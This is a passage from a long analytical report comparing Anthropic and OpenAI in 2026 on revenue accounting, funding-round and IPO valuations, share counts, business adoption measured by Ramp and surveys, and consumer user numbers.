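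The comparison is close only in early April. The 17% is a six-month average, and the rate in early April may have been a few points higher or lower. If it was above 20%, OpenAI was still ahead when Anthropic announced its $30 billion.

OpenAI would not have stayed ahead for long, because Anthropic was growing so fast. With net reporting at the 2025 rate of fees, Anthropic passed OpenAI about a week later, in late March. At 17% the delay is about two weeks, to the first days of April. Even if Dresser's 27% had been right, Anthropic would have needed reported revenue of only $33 billion or $34 billion to pass OpenAI. At its pace that spring, it reached this around mid-April, so her memo would have been out of date within days of the press reports about it.

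Cloud companies would have had to keep more than 80 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through them to erase its lead over OpenAI in either the second or the third quarter. With fees at 17%, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $9.6 billion in the second quarter and $14.1 billion in the third, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion and $10 billion. Subtracting the fees does move the month when Anthropic's total for the year caught up with OpenAI's from May to June.

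In September Axios compared Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion with OpenAI's $40 billion. Using the range of 6% to 10%, it calculated that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead on a net basis. At 17% the lead would have been about $14 billion, a little over half of the reported $25 billion.

### Adding Microsoft's share to OpenAI's revenue

The other way to compare the companies on the same basis is to report both companies' revenue gross, which means adding Microsoft's share of Azure sales of OpenAI's models to OpenAI's revenue. In early April, that share would have had to be $6 billion a year for OpenAI to match Anthropic. Microsoft kept 80% of each sale, so Azure would have had to sell $7.5 billion of OpenAI's models a year. OpenAI's 20% would have been $1.5 billion, or about 6% of its reported revenue.

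Outsiders cannot tell whether Azure sold that much, but it seems plausible for one of the largest cloud companies. If it did, OpenAI was still ahead in early April on a gross basis. OpenAI could hardly argue this, though, because it would have to count money that went to Microsoft, and it criticises Anthropic for doing the same with Amazon and Google.

The sales required in the later quarters are much harder to believe. On the same terms, Microsoft would have had to sell $6.1 billion of OpenAI's models in the second quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire reported revenue, and $8.7 billion in the third.

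The accounting could therefore have determined which company ranked first by annualised revenue between the second half of March, when Anthropic's reported figure passed OpenAI's, and some time in April. By mid-May, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion and OpenAI's was probably about $27 billion. A different accounting method could have put OpenAI ahead then only if partners' fees took 43% of Anthropic's revenue, or if Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models at a rate of $25 billion a year.

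## What investors said each company was worth

Anthropic's funding round of 28 May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March, for the first time, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported. In early November OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and regained the lead, which it held for less than two weeks. Anthropic then listed on the stock market, and from that day its value depended on its share price and on which shares were counted.

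Half a year before the May round, investors valued OpenAI well above Anthropic. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic's was $183 billion in September and about $350 billion in November, after Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest.

### How a funding round sets a valuation

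A private company has no daily share price. It gets a valuation when it sells new shares, because the buyers and the company must agree on what the existing business is worth. That is the pre-money valuation, and dividing it by the number of existing shares gives the price of a new one. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation:

pre-money valuation + cash raised = post-money valuation

new investors' share of the company = cash raised / post-money valuation

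Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round in May at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, bringing its post-money valuation to $965 billion. On those figures, the new investors held about 6.7% of the company (65/965).

The real percentage was about 16%, more than twice as high, because some of the $65 billion bought shares at much lower prices. The *Anthropic stock* page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists $59.5 billion at $589.01 a share and $5.5 billion at either $50.48 or $20.93. Both low prices also appear in Forge's entries for earlier rounds, so the $5.5 billion was probably old loans that converted into shares on terms fixed long before. It bought about 10% of the company, while the $59.5 billion bought only 6.2%.

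Cloud companies had already committed about $15 billion of the cash in this round, including $5 billion that Amazon announced in April, according to Roytburg (2026). That leaves about $50 billion in new commitments.

In September Anthropic split each share into ten, which turns $589.01 into $58.90. All share prices below are adjusted for the split. Investors in the February round had paid $25.91 a share, so the share price rose 127% in three and a half months. Anthropic's valuation rose 154% over the same period, from $380 billion to $965 billion, because the company also had more shares by then.

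OpenAI's round in March was nearly twice as large. OpenAI set out in February to raise $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. More investors joined, and the round closed at $122 billion. The pre-money valuation stayed the same, so the post-money valuation rose only by the additional $12 billion, from $840 billion to $852 billion.

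| | Anthropic (28 May) | OpenAI (31 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $900 billion | $730 billion |
| Cash raised | $65 billion | $122 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $965 billion | $852 billion |
| New investors' share, by the formula | 6.7% | 14.3% |

Excluding the new cash (pre-money), investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion and OpenAI at $730 billion, a gap of $170 billion. Including it (post-money), the valuations were $965 billion and $852 billion, a gap of $113 billion. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026) compares the post-money figures. The pre-money figures are better for judging what investors thought of the two businesses, because the post-money figures also include the newly raised money, and OpenAI had raised more. In early May, AI Weekly Wrap-Up compared a pre-money $900 billion for Anthropic with a post-money $850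 billion for OpenAI, which made the gap look smaller than it was on either basis.

OpenAI's post-money valuation also includes cash it had not received. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Without that $35 billion, the valuation would have been $817 billion.

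### What such a price leaves out

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is the price per share that some investors paid for a small part of the company, multiplied by the total number of shares. It does not mean that anyone offered $965 billion for the whole company. Most existing shareholders neither bought nor sold.

Just three investors, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's round. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to AI companies, so part of what they invest may come back to them as sales. Anthropic's round had a wider group of financial investors, led by four firms that each put in more than $2 billion, but it also included cloud companies and memory-chip makers.

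New investors usually get better terms than employees who hold ordinary shares. Forge lists a liquidation preference for the May round, which lets investors take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders get anything if someone buys the company cheaply. If a buyer had later paid half of $965 billion for Anthropic, an investor from the May round could have taken back the full $58.90 per share, while an ordinary share would have brought less than $29.45. An ordinary share was therefore worth somewhat less than $58.90 in May, so multiplying that price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. The overstatement is probably small for a company that buyers expect to keep growing.

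Investors set OpenAI's $730 billion valuation in February and Anthropic's $900 billion valuation in May, so the May headlines compared figures from three months apart. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in between. Investors last priced both companies in the same month in February, when Anthropic was worth less than half as much as OpenAI. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*, at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, compared with OpenAI's $730 billion.

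All these prices also depend on guesses about revenue several years away. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion made sense if Anthropic had revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and kept 40% to 50% of it after the cost of serving customers. If it kept less than 35%, PitchBook thought the fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. Wang reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that by August investors were pricing the coming share sale on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Because so much of the value depends on revenue that far off, a modest change in investors' mood can move it by hundreds of billions of dollars.

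### Resale prices before the listing

Existing shares in both companies trade at the same time on the secondary market, so prices there avoid the problem of comparing valuations from different dates. In late April, OpenAI was quoted at $880 billion, 3% above its March valuation, so traders thought that valuation was still about right. Anthropic was quoted at $1 trillion, more than two and a half times its February valuation. These quotes are the best evidence that investors already valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI a month before the May round.

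These share prices are weak evidence of Anthropic's value, however, because very few shares were for sale and some of the demand was for prestige. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Surged to a $1 Trillion Valuation* reports that Glen Anderson, who runs Rainmaker Securities, a broker of private shares, said many buyers cared less about the return than about being able to call themselves Anthropic investors. Some people offered their homes in exchange for stock, and one shareholder asked for a price that valued the company at $1.15 trillion.

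Many buyers may also not have owned the shares they paid for. By 12 May Anthropic was warning in its online help centre that any sale of its shares without its board's approval was void and that it would not recognise the buyer as a shareholder. Perera (2026), in *The Trillion-Dollar Fracture*, points out that this is much stronger than saying such sales are restricted, though a court might not uphold it in every case. Anthropic also warned about new offerings on Forge and on Hiive, another marketplace. Forge says it arranges trades only with the approval of the company concerned.

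In April, Anthropic let current and former employees and some other shareholders sell 180 million shares at $25.91 each, the price from February, for a total of $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Unofficial quotes that month were more than twice as high. Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the sellers. At the price of the May round, the same shares would have been worth $10.6 billion.

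The unofficial quotes proved more accurate. Only a month after traders had quoted $1 trillion, investors agreed on $900 billion before new money. In October the quotes were $85.10 a share on Nasdaq Private Market and about $90.80 from the data provider Notice, again close to the eventual listing price of $83. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* collected these figures and also found the board's own estimate in a footnote to the prospectus. Anthropic had recorded a $2 billion expense for matching its employees' charitable gifts, which it settled with about 28 million shares. That works out to $71.43 a share for 30 September, or about $1.2 trillion for the company. The board had discounted the price because nobody could yet trade the shares freely.

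| Date | How the price arose | Price per share | Value of Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | Protos; Forge |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $14.10 | $183 billion | Protos |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $25.91 | $380 billion | Protos |
| April | Sale that Anthropic approved | $25.91 | | IBTimes UK |
| April | Resale quotes | | $1 trillion | Entrepreneur |
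| May | Funding round | $58.90 | $965 billion | Protos |
| 30 September | Board's estimate | About $71 | About $1.2 trillion | Protos |
| 9 October | Resale quote | $85.10 | About $1.5 trillion | Protos |

### OpenAI's $1.25 trillion

Both companies filed confidential drafts of a prospectus in June. Anthropic announced its filing on 1 June, and many observers thought it had gained an advantage. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Saini and Wang that OpenAI might be in the better position, since it could see how investors reacted to Anthropic's accounts before committing to a price.

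OpenAI put off its own listing, a decision Altman attributed to AI safety, and sought private money instead. By 16 September it was in talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion (Gulf News, *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, 2026), and later that month it was asking for $1.4 trillion. Technology shares then fell as investors worried about the cost of AI, and by 23 October OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion (Ghaffary and Torrence, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*, 2026). Two investors told Reuters that it had originally wanted $1.5 trillion (CNA, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*).

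OpenAI had received about $11 billion of the round by 6 November, and people close to the deal expected it to reach as much as $20 billion within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Sequoia Capital, which had helped lead Anthropic's round in May, took part. By 12 November OpenAI had raised $15 billion of the $30 billion it had first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. A week later Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, although OpenAI had raised only half of its original target. No later total has come out.

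The $1.25 trillion seems to be a pre-money figure. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* describes it that way, citing CNBC, while most other reports do not specify. If so, OpenAI's post-money valuation was $1.265 trillion with $15 billion in hand, and would be $1.27 trillion with $20 billion. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with Anthropic.

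By their most recent funding rounds, OpenAI was now ahead by 30%, at $1.25 trillion against $965 billion, but Anthropic's price was more than five months old. The headlines in May had the opposite problem, because they compared a new price for Anthropic with an old one for OpenAI. Anthropic's board had already valued the company at about $1.2 trillion as of the end of September. Potential buyers of its shares were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in early November, according to Bloomberg's sources, and about $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' sources. On that evidence, the two companies were roughly level or Anthropic was somewhat ahead.

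OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. The delay may hold back most of Amazon's investment, because $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either listing or reaching artificial general intelligence.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

A company going public names a price range, collects orders, and sets the final price the night before trading begins. On 10 November Anthropic named a range of $70 to $78 a share. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reported that the banks had briefly seen terms that went up to $80, which Anthropic withdrew within hours. Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation earlier in the autumn, so the range disappointed some. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique thought the low range was deliberate and would let investors bid the price up, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026).

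Investors bid up the price of Anthropic's IPO. On 18 November the company set it at $83 a share and increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million, which made it the largest IPO ever at about $81 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Seven suppliers of chips and computing power, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

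Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the listing price. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company on track for a $2 trillion valuation. The price fell to $97.17 by the end of the day. It dropped below $83 for the first time on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA. The shares recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November and at a record $126 on 4 December, when news of OpenAI's missed revenue target pulled down most other AI shares, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

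Investors still paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's sales than for each dollar of OpenAI's. At $83 a share, and on the widest count of shares, Anthropic was worth about 18 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. In the spring the multiples had been about 21 for Anthropic and 36 for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from accounting, since OpenAI leaves Microsoft's share of Azure sales out of its revenue. The rest suggests that investors expected more growth from OpenAI, or more profit on each sale.

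### Thirteen billion shares or eighteen

On the night of the IPO, news organisations reported two valuations for Anthropic, $1.5 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Head Topics' *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83, Raises Up to $89.6B at $1.5T Valuation* gives both. They are based on the same share price but different numbers of shares.

Market capitalisation uses only shares that exist. The fully diluted value adds shares that the company has promised or may issue, mostly to its staff. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) breaks the total down as follows:

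- 13.20 billion shares in issue after the IPO and the private sale
- 1.77 billion shares that employees have options to buy
- 1.07 billion shares that employees will receive if they stay long enough, called restricted stock units
- 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has reserved for future grants and that nobody yet holds

Together these make about 18.1 billion shares. The price range supports that number, since a fully diluted value of $1.405 trillion at $78 a share implies 18.0 billion. Reports of market capitalisation after the listing imply under 14 billion. CNA's figure of $1.63 trillion at $122.18 implies 13.3 billion, the expected count if the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. AktienCheck uses 13.7 billion.

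The gap hardly mattered in early December, but in late November it decided which company was worth more:

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 (IPO) | Value at $73.85 (25 November) | Value at $126 (4 December) | Share price that equals OpenAI's $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In issue | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $0.97 trillion | $1.66 trillion | $95 |
| Also options and restricted stock | 16.0 billion | $1.33 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $78 |
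| Also shares reserved for future grants | 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion | $1.34 trillion | $2.28 trillion | $69 |

By market capitalisation, Anthropic was below OpenAI at the IPO price and slightly above it at the first day's close. It was below again by 24 November and stayed there until 30 November. If all 18.1 billion shares are counted, Anthropic never fell below OpenAI, because its share price stayed well above the $69 at which the two would have been equal.

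OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is almost certainly a fully diluted figure, so it should be compared with Anthropic's fully diluted value. OpenAI has not published its number of shares, but investors in private rounds normally use a fully diluted count because they want to know what share of the company they will own once employees have received everything they are due. Anthropic's May round followed this practice. Dividing its $965 billion valuation by the $58.90 share price gives 16.4 billion shares, whereas Anthropic had only about 11.9 billion in issue just before the IPO. Verdict also described the $840 billion valuation at which OpenAI's March round began as "fully diluted".

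Mixing the two counts can mislead even in comparisons involving only Anthropic. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compared a market capitalisation of $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range with the $965 billion from May, which looks like a gain of 6%. But shares bought in the May round at $58.90 were now priced at $78, a gain of 32%.

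There is a good case for including the options. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports from the filing that employees can buy those shares for an average of $2.91 each. When a share is worth $83, an option is worth nearly as much. The case for the restricted stock is a little weaker, because some employees will leave before they receive it. The case is weakest for the 2.05 billion reserved shares, which nobody owns and Anthropic might take years to hand out.

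Those reserved shares are the only reason for doubt about 25 November. At that day's low, Anthropic was worth $1.34 trillion with them included, but only $1.18 trillion, less than OpenAI, without them. Investors in the May round seem to have counted a similar reserve. Subtracting the newly sold shares from the 18.1 billion leaves 16.8 billion, close to the 16.4 billion counted in May, while subtracting the reserve as well leaves only 14.8 billion. If OpenAI's investors also counted reserved shares, Anthropic stayed ahead throughout. Otherwise it fell behind, but only for part of a trading day, since its shares never closed below $81.91.

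The number of shares can still grow. Anthropic has issued 847 million shares, a little under 5% of the fully diluted total, to a subsidiary it set up for public benefit, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each time the share price rises by another 50%, the board may add at most another 2%. The first such level is $124.50, 50% above the IPO price, and the shares closed above it on 4 December.

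At that day's close of $126, Anthropic was worth at least $400 billion more than OpenAI on every count. But only about 1.2 billion of its shares, or 9%, trade freely, according to AktienCheck. Those shares changed hands almost three times on average in the first eleven trading days. Some buyers were anticipating 21 December, when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index and funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares. JPMorgan expects the funds to need about $12.7 billion worth, or 101 million shares. On 15 December, the first restriction on sales by existing shareholders ends, and they can then sell up to 303 million shares. OpenAI's valuation dates from before the report that its revenue had stalled, and investors have not yet had to set a new one.

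## Paying businesses and individual users

Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the number of American businesses that pay for its products. On 13 May, news outlets reported that this had happened in April, based on figures from the payments company Ramp. A month later, Ramp issued revised figures that showed OpenAI still ahead in April and Anthropic ahead from May. OpenAI never lost its lead among individual users. By the autumn, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and no estimate puts Claude close to that.

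### How Ramp counts businesses

Ramp can see what its customers buy because they pay with its cards and run their bills through its software. It searches the merchant names and individual lines on receipts and bills for AI products. Ramp counts a business as having adopted Anthropic in a given month if it paid for any Anthropic product that month by card, invoice or bank transfer. The Ramp AI Index is the share of all businesses in the sample that did so. The sample grew from over 30,000 businesses in Ramp (2025) to more than 70,000 by June 2026 and more than 85,000 by the autumn.

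Payment data avoids one weakness of surveys, which is that people interpret "using AI" differently. But Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. In April, 50.6% of them paid for some AI product. The US Census Bureau's representative survey found only 19.8% of firms using AI in the period ending 3 May, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The Census question also covers free tools, which should make its figure higher than Ramp's, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of company that chooses Ramp. Ramp concedes that this is "a fair criticism". The "34.4% of businesses" in the May headlines referred only to businesses on Ramp, and the national figure was probably far lower.

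Ramp's investors include Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, and Iconiq, which has invested in Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic led in April

In January, 35.9% of businesses paid for OpenAI and 19.5% paid for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Anthropic then gained more than six percentage points in March and another 3.8 in April, while OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April. The resulting figures, which made headlines, were 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI.

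Ramp's next release, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), published on 9 June, put OpenAI's share at 39.5% for May. Ramp described this as "essentially flat", down 0.1 points, so it must have raised OpenAI's April figure to 39.6%, about seven points above the one it first published. The release mentions changes in method meant to capture more of what companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's share rose by 2.5 points to 41%, so its revised April figure was 38.5%.

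OpenAI therefore led Anthropic by 1.1 points in April on the revised figures. Ramp still wrote that Anthropic was "remaining the leader", although Anthropic led only on the figures that Ramp had just replaced.

| Month (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, old method | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| April, implied by the revision | 38.5% | 39.6% | −1.1 |
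| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| August | 43.5% | 39.5% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

A gap of 1.1 points is small, fewer than 800 businesses in a sample of 70,000, but too large to be a rounding error. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gave 43.8% and 39.8% for the two companies in August. In the only later restatement that can be checked, Ramp lowered both figures by 0.3 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

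Before the revision, the figures showed OpenAI losing customers, with its share falling from a peak of 36.8% in December to 32.3% in April. The revised figures show its share holding steady at between 39% and 40% from April to August and gaining a point in September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes Ramp's data, and its FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes OpenAI's share as having levelled off after 2025 and mentions no fall. Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI by adding customers while OpenAI kept its own.

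Data from Okta, which sells software that employees use to log in to their work applications, give an earlier date than Ramp's. Okta examined anonymised logins at more than 20,000 organisations and found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in company accounts in March and in monthly users in April. Okta's customers differ from Ramp's, and its data leave out companies that reach the models through a cloud service, so the two dates need not agree. The evidence can only place the overtaking between March and May.

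Okta's figures also show that both companies were much smaller than Microsoft. Anthropic had fewer than half as many company accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Okta has counted Microsoft 365 since before the product had any generative AI, so the count presumably includes many people who used it only for email.

### What one payment can hide

A business with a single $20 subscription adds as much to Anthropic's share in the index as one that spends $20 million. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of about $10,200 per employee. That top 1% brings in most of the money, so a supplier could lead the index and still be well behind in sales.

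The index also counts a business twice if it pays both companies, and many do. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. The size of the overlap follows from the April figures as first published. If *U* is the share of businesses that paid at least one of the two, then adding the two companies' shares counts the overlap twice:

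34.4% + 32.3% = *U* + 0.52 × *U*

This gives a *U* of about 44%. Around 23% of businesses on Ramp paid both companies, 12% paid only Anthropic, and 9% or 10% paid only OpenAI. The lead reported in the news was the difference of about two points between the last two groups.

The overlap has not shrunk since. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must have paid both, which is more than half of each company's customers. These businesses can move most of their work from one supplier to the other without changing the index, as long as they keep a subscription with each.

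Ramp cannot see free accounts or subscriptions that employees buy for themselves and use at work. It records only about 4.5% of businesses as paying Google for AI, and says this is probably too low because many get Gemini as part of their office software. Ramp may also have trouble identifying businesses that buy Claude on an Amazon bill, and about half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. A payment also doesn't show that anyone used the product.

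Kharazian admitted in the October issue of Ramp Economics Lab to sometimes questioning the measure's value. It mattered more when AI was new and OpenAI dominated. Now that over half of Ramp's customers pay for AI, and many pay several suppliers, growth has to come mostly from existing customers using more AI.

### OpenAI's objection and the larger companies

OpenAI rejected the May result on other grounds. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI's large projects with businesses "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". This did not quite describe Ramp's data accurately, since Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers. But the June revision gives the objection some support. It raised OpenAI's April figure by 7.3 points and Anthropic's by only 4.1, so the old method seems to have missed more of OpenAI's customers, though part of the change may come from the larger sample.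 Ramp's data also leaves out any large company that handles its payments through another provider.

Large companies preferred OpenAI at the start of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers of companies with revenue of at least $500 million. It found that 78% used OpenAI's models in their actual operations and 44% used Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also cites supporting data from Yipit on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, with OpenAI at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%.

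In January, OpenAI had 1.8 times as many customers as Anthropic on Ramp, the same ratio as in the a16z survey. Adoption levels differ between the two sources because big companies are more likely to buy AI of any kind, but Ramp's mix of smaller companies did not favour Anthropic at that time.

By the autumn, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than 11,900 customers had reached that level by the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier. OpenAI has not published an equivalent count, but it has said that its models reach more than two million businesses, which could include very small ones (CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

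The most detailed estimate of business spending comes from *2026* (2026), the annual report on AI in business by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies for the report between 8 and 26 September, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo estimates that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on connecting their own software to AI models, up from 40% a year before. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

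Each investor had backed the company that came first in its survey, but the surveys measured different things. Menlo's market shares leave out chat subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong, while a16z asked about all spending on models and ran its survey before Anthropic's growth in the spring. Menlo's result is also in line with the companies' accounts. Menlo put Anthropic's share at 1.8 times OpenAI's, and Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

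Ramp also tracks this kind of spending among customers that use its software to monitor token costs, though it warns that the sample is not representative. In the week ending 25 September, around the time of Menlo's survey, Anthropic received 51.3% of these customers' token spending and OpenAI 44.2%, a much narrower gap than Menlo estimated. Four weeks later, the shares were 60.5% and 35.1%. They evidently move a lot from week to week, because Kharazian reports that over October as a whole, token spending grew slightly faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

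On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, developers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports this, along with an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of 162 organisations that named a main platform for coordinating their AI agents, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Anthropic had come first in June and Microsoft in July. Marshall attributes the changes to a different mix of respondents each month, and says that the August figures are a snapshot and don't show a trend.

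| Source | When (2026) | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | January | Large companies using the models in operations | 44% | 78% |
| Marshall | August | Choice of main platform for agents | 11% | 33% |
| Menlo Ventures | September | Share of spending on connecting software to models | 55% | 31% |
| Ramp | Week to 25 September | Share of spending on tokens | 51.3% | 44.2% |
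| Ramp | Week to 23 October | Share of spending on tokens | 60.5% | 35.1% |
| Ramp | October | Businesses that paid anything | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI still leads on one of the more recent measures, but that measure is the least stable one. Anthropic was ahead on customer spending in the autumn by a wide but changeable margin. Its lead in the number of paying businesses is much narrower.

### Individual users

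ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, fewer than OpenAI had planned. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The next 200 million came much faster. Sacra cites Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, as saying that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November.

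Some reports count monthly users, who always outnumber weekly users because they include people who open the app only occasionally. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May (Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*), months before OpenAI reported a billion weekly users.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. On 2 December OpenAI announced that more than 100 million did pay, counting both consumers and employees on business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In February it had over 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The combined total therefore rose by about 70%, while weekly users rose by a third.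 Some articles make it look as if the total doubled, because they compare the 100 million with the 50 million consumer subscribers alone. About 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users now pay, up from between 6% and 7%.

Anthropic does not publish weekly users. The best available figure is the roughly 40 million customers it disclosed at its IPO, without separating consumers from businesses. Most of them probably pay, judging by Anthropic's financial accounts. It collected roughly $1.4 billion in subscription fees in October, or $35 per customer, which is a plausible average if most pay about $20 a month and a minority have much more expensive plans. If so, ChatGPT has about two and a half times as many paying users as Claude.

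The gap in total users is wider. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Google's Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude (MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). By that forecast, ChatGPT has about seven times as many US users as Claude. At work, however, Okta found that more people were logging in to Anthropic's products than to OpenAI's by April. Most people who use Claude seem to do so because their employer pays for it.

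Claude briefly overtook ChatGPT on one consumer measure, weekly app downloads in the US, at the beginning of March. Later in the year, downloads also shifted towards Claude in India, the biggest market for both companies. Asianet Newsable cites Sensor Tower data showing that Claude's downloads there rose more than 15-fold in a year while ChatGPT's fell by 21%, and concludes that OpenAI "appears to be losing steam with users".

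That conclusion doesn't follow, because downloads count only new installations. An app that most interested people already have will get fewer downloads even if everyone keeps using it. ChatGPT's worldwide users increased by hundreds of millions during the same year. Fifteen-fold growth is also easier from a small base, and Sensor Tower's figures, as Asianet Newsable reports them, are growth rates, so they don't show which app Indians downloaded more.

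OpenAI's revenue is still small relative to its number of users. Its $50 billion of annualised revenue comes to about $42 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, and the average consumer brings in less than that because part of the money comes from businesses.

### Tokens instead of revenue

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, said that revenue "is not as important as measuring tokens" in an interview quoted by Asianet Newsable around the time of Anthropic's IPO. He argued that tokens are the service both companies supply. OpenAI has invested heavily in computing power and its own chips, so its tokens cost less to produce, and it charges less for them. Its share of tokens is therefore growing while its revenue lags, and he expects this to matter more by 2030 than any one quarter's results.

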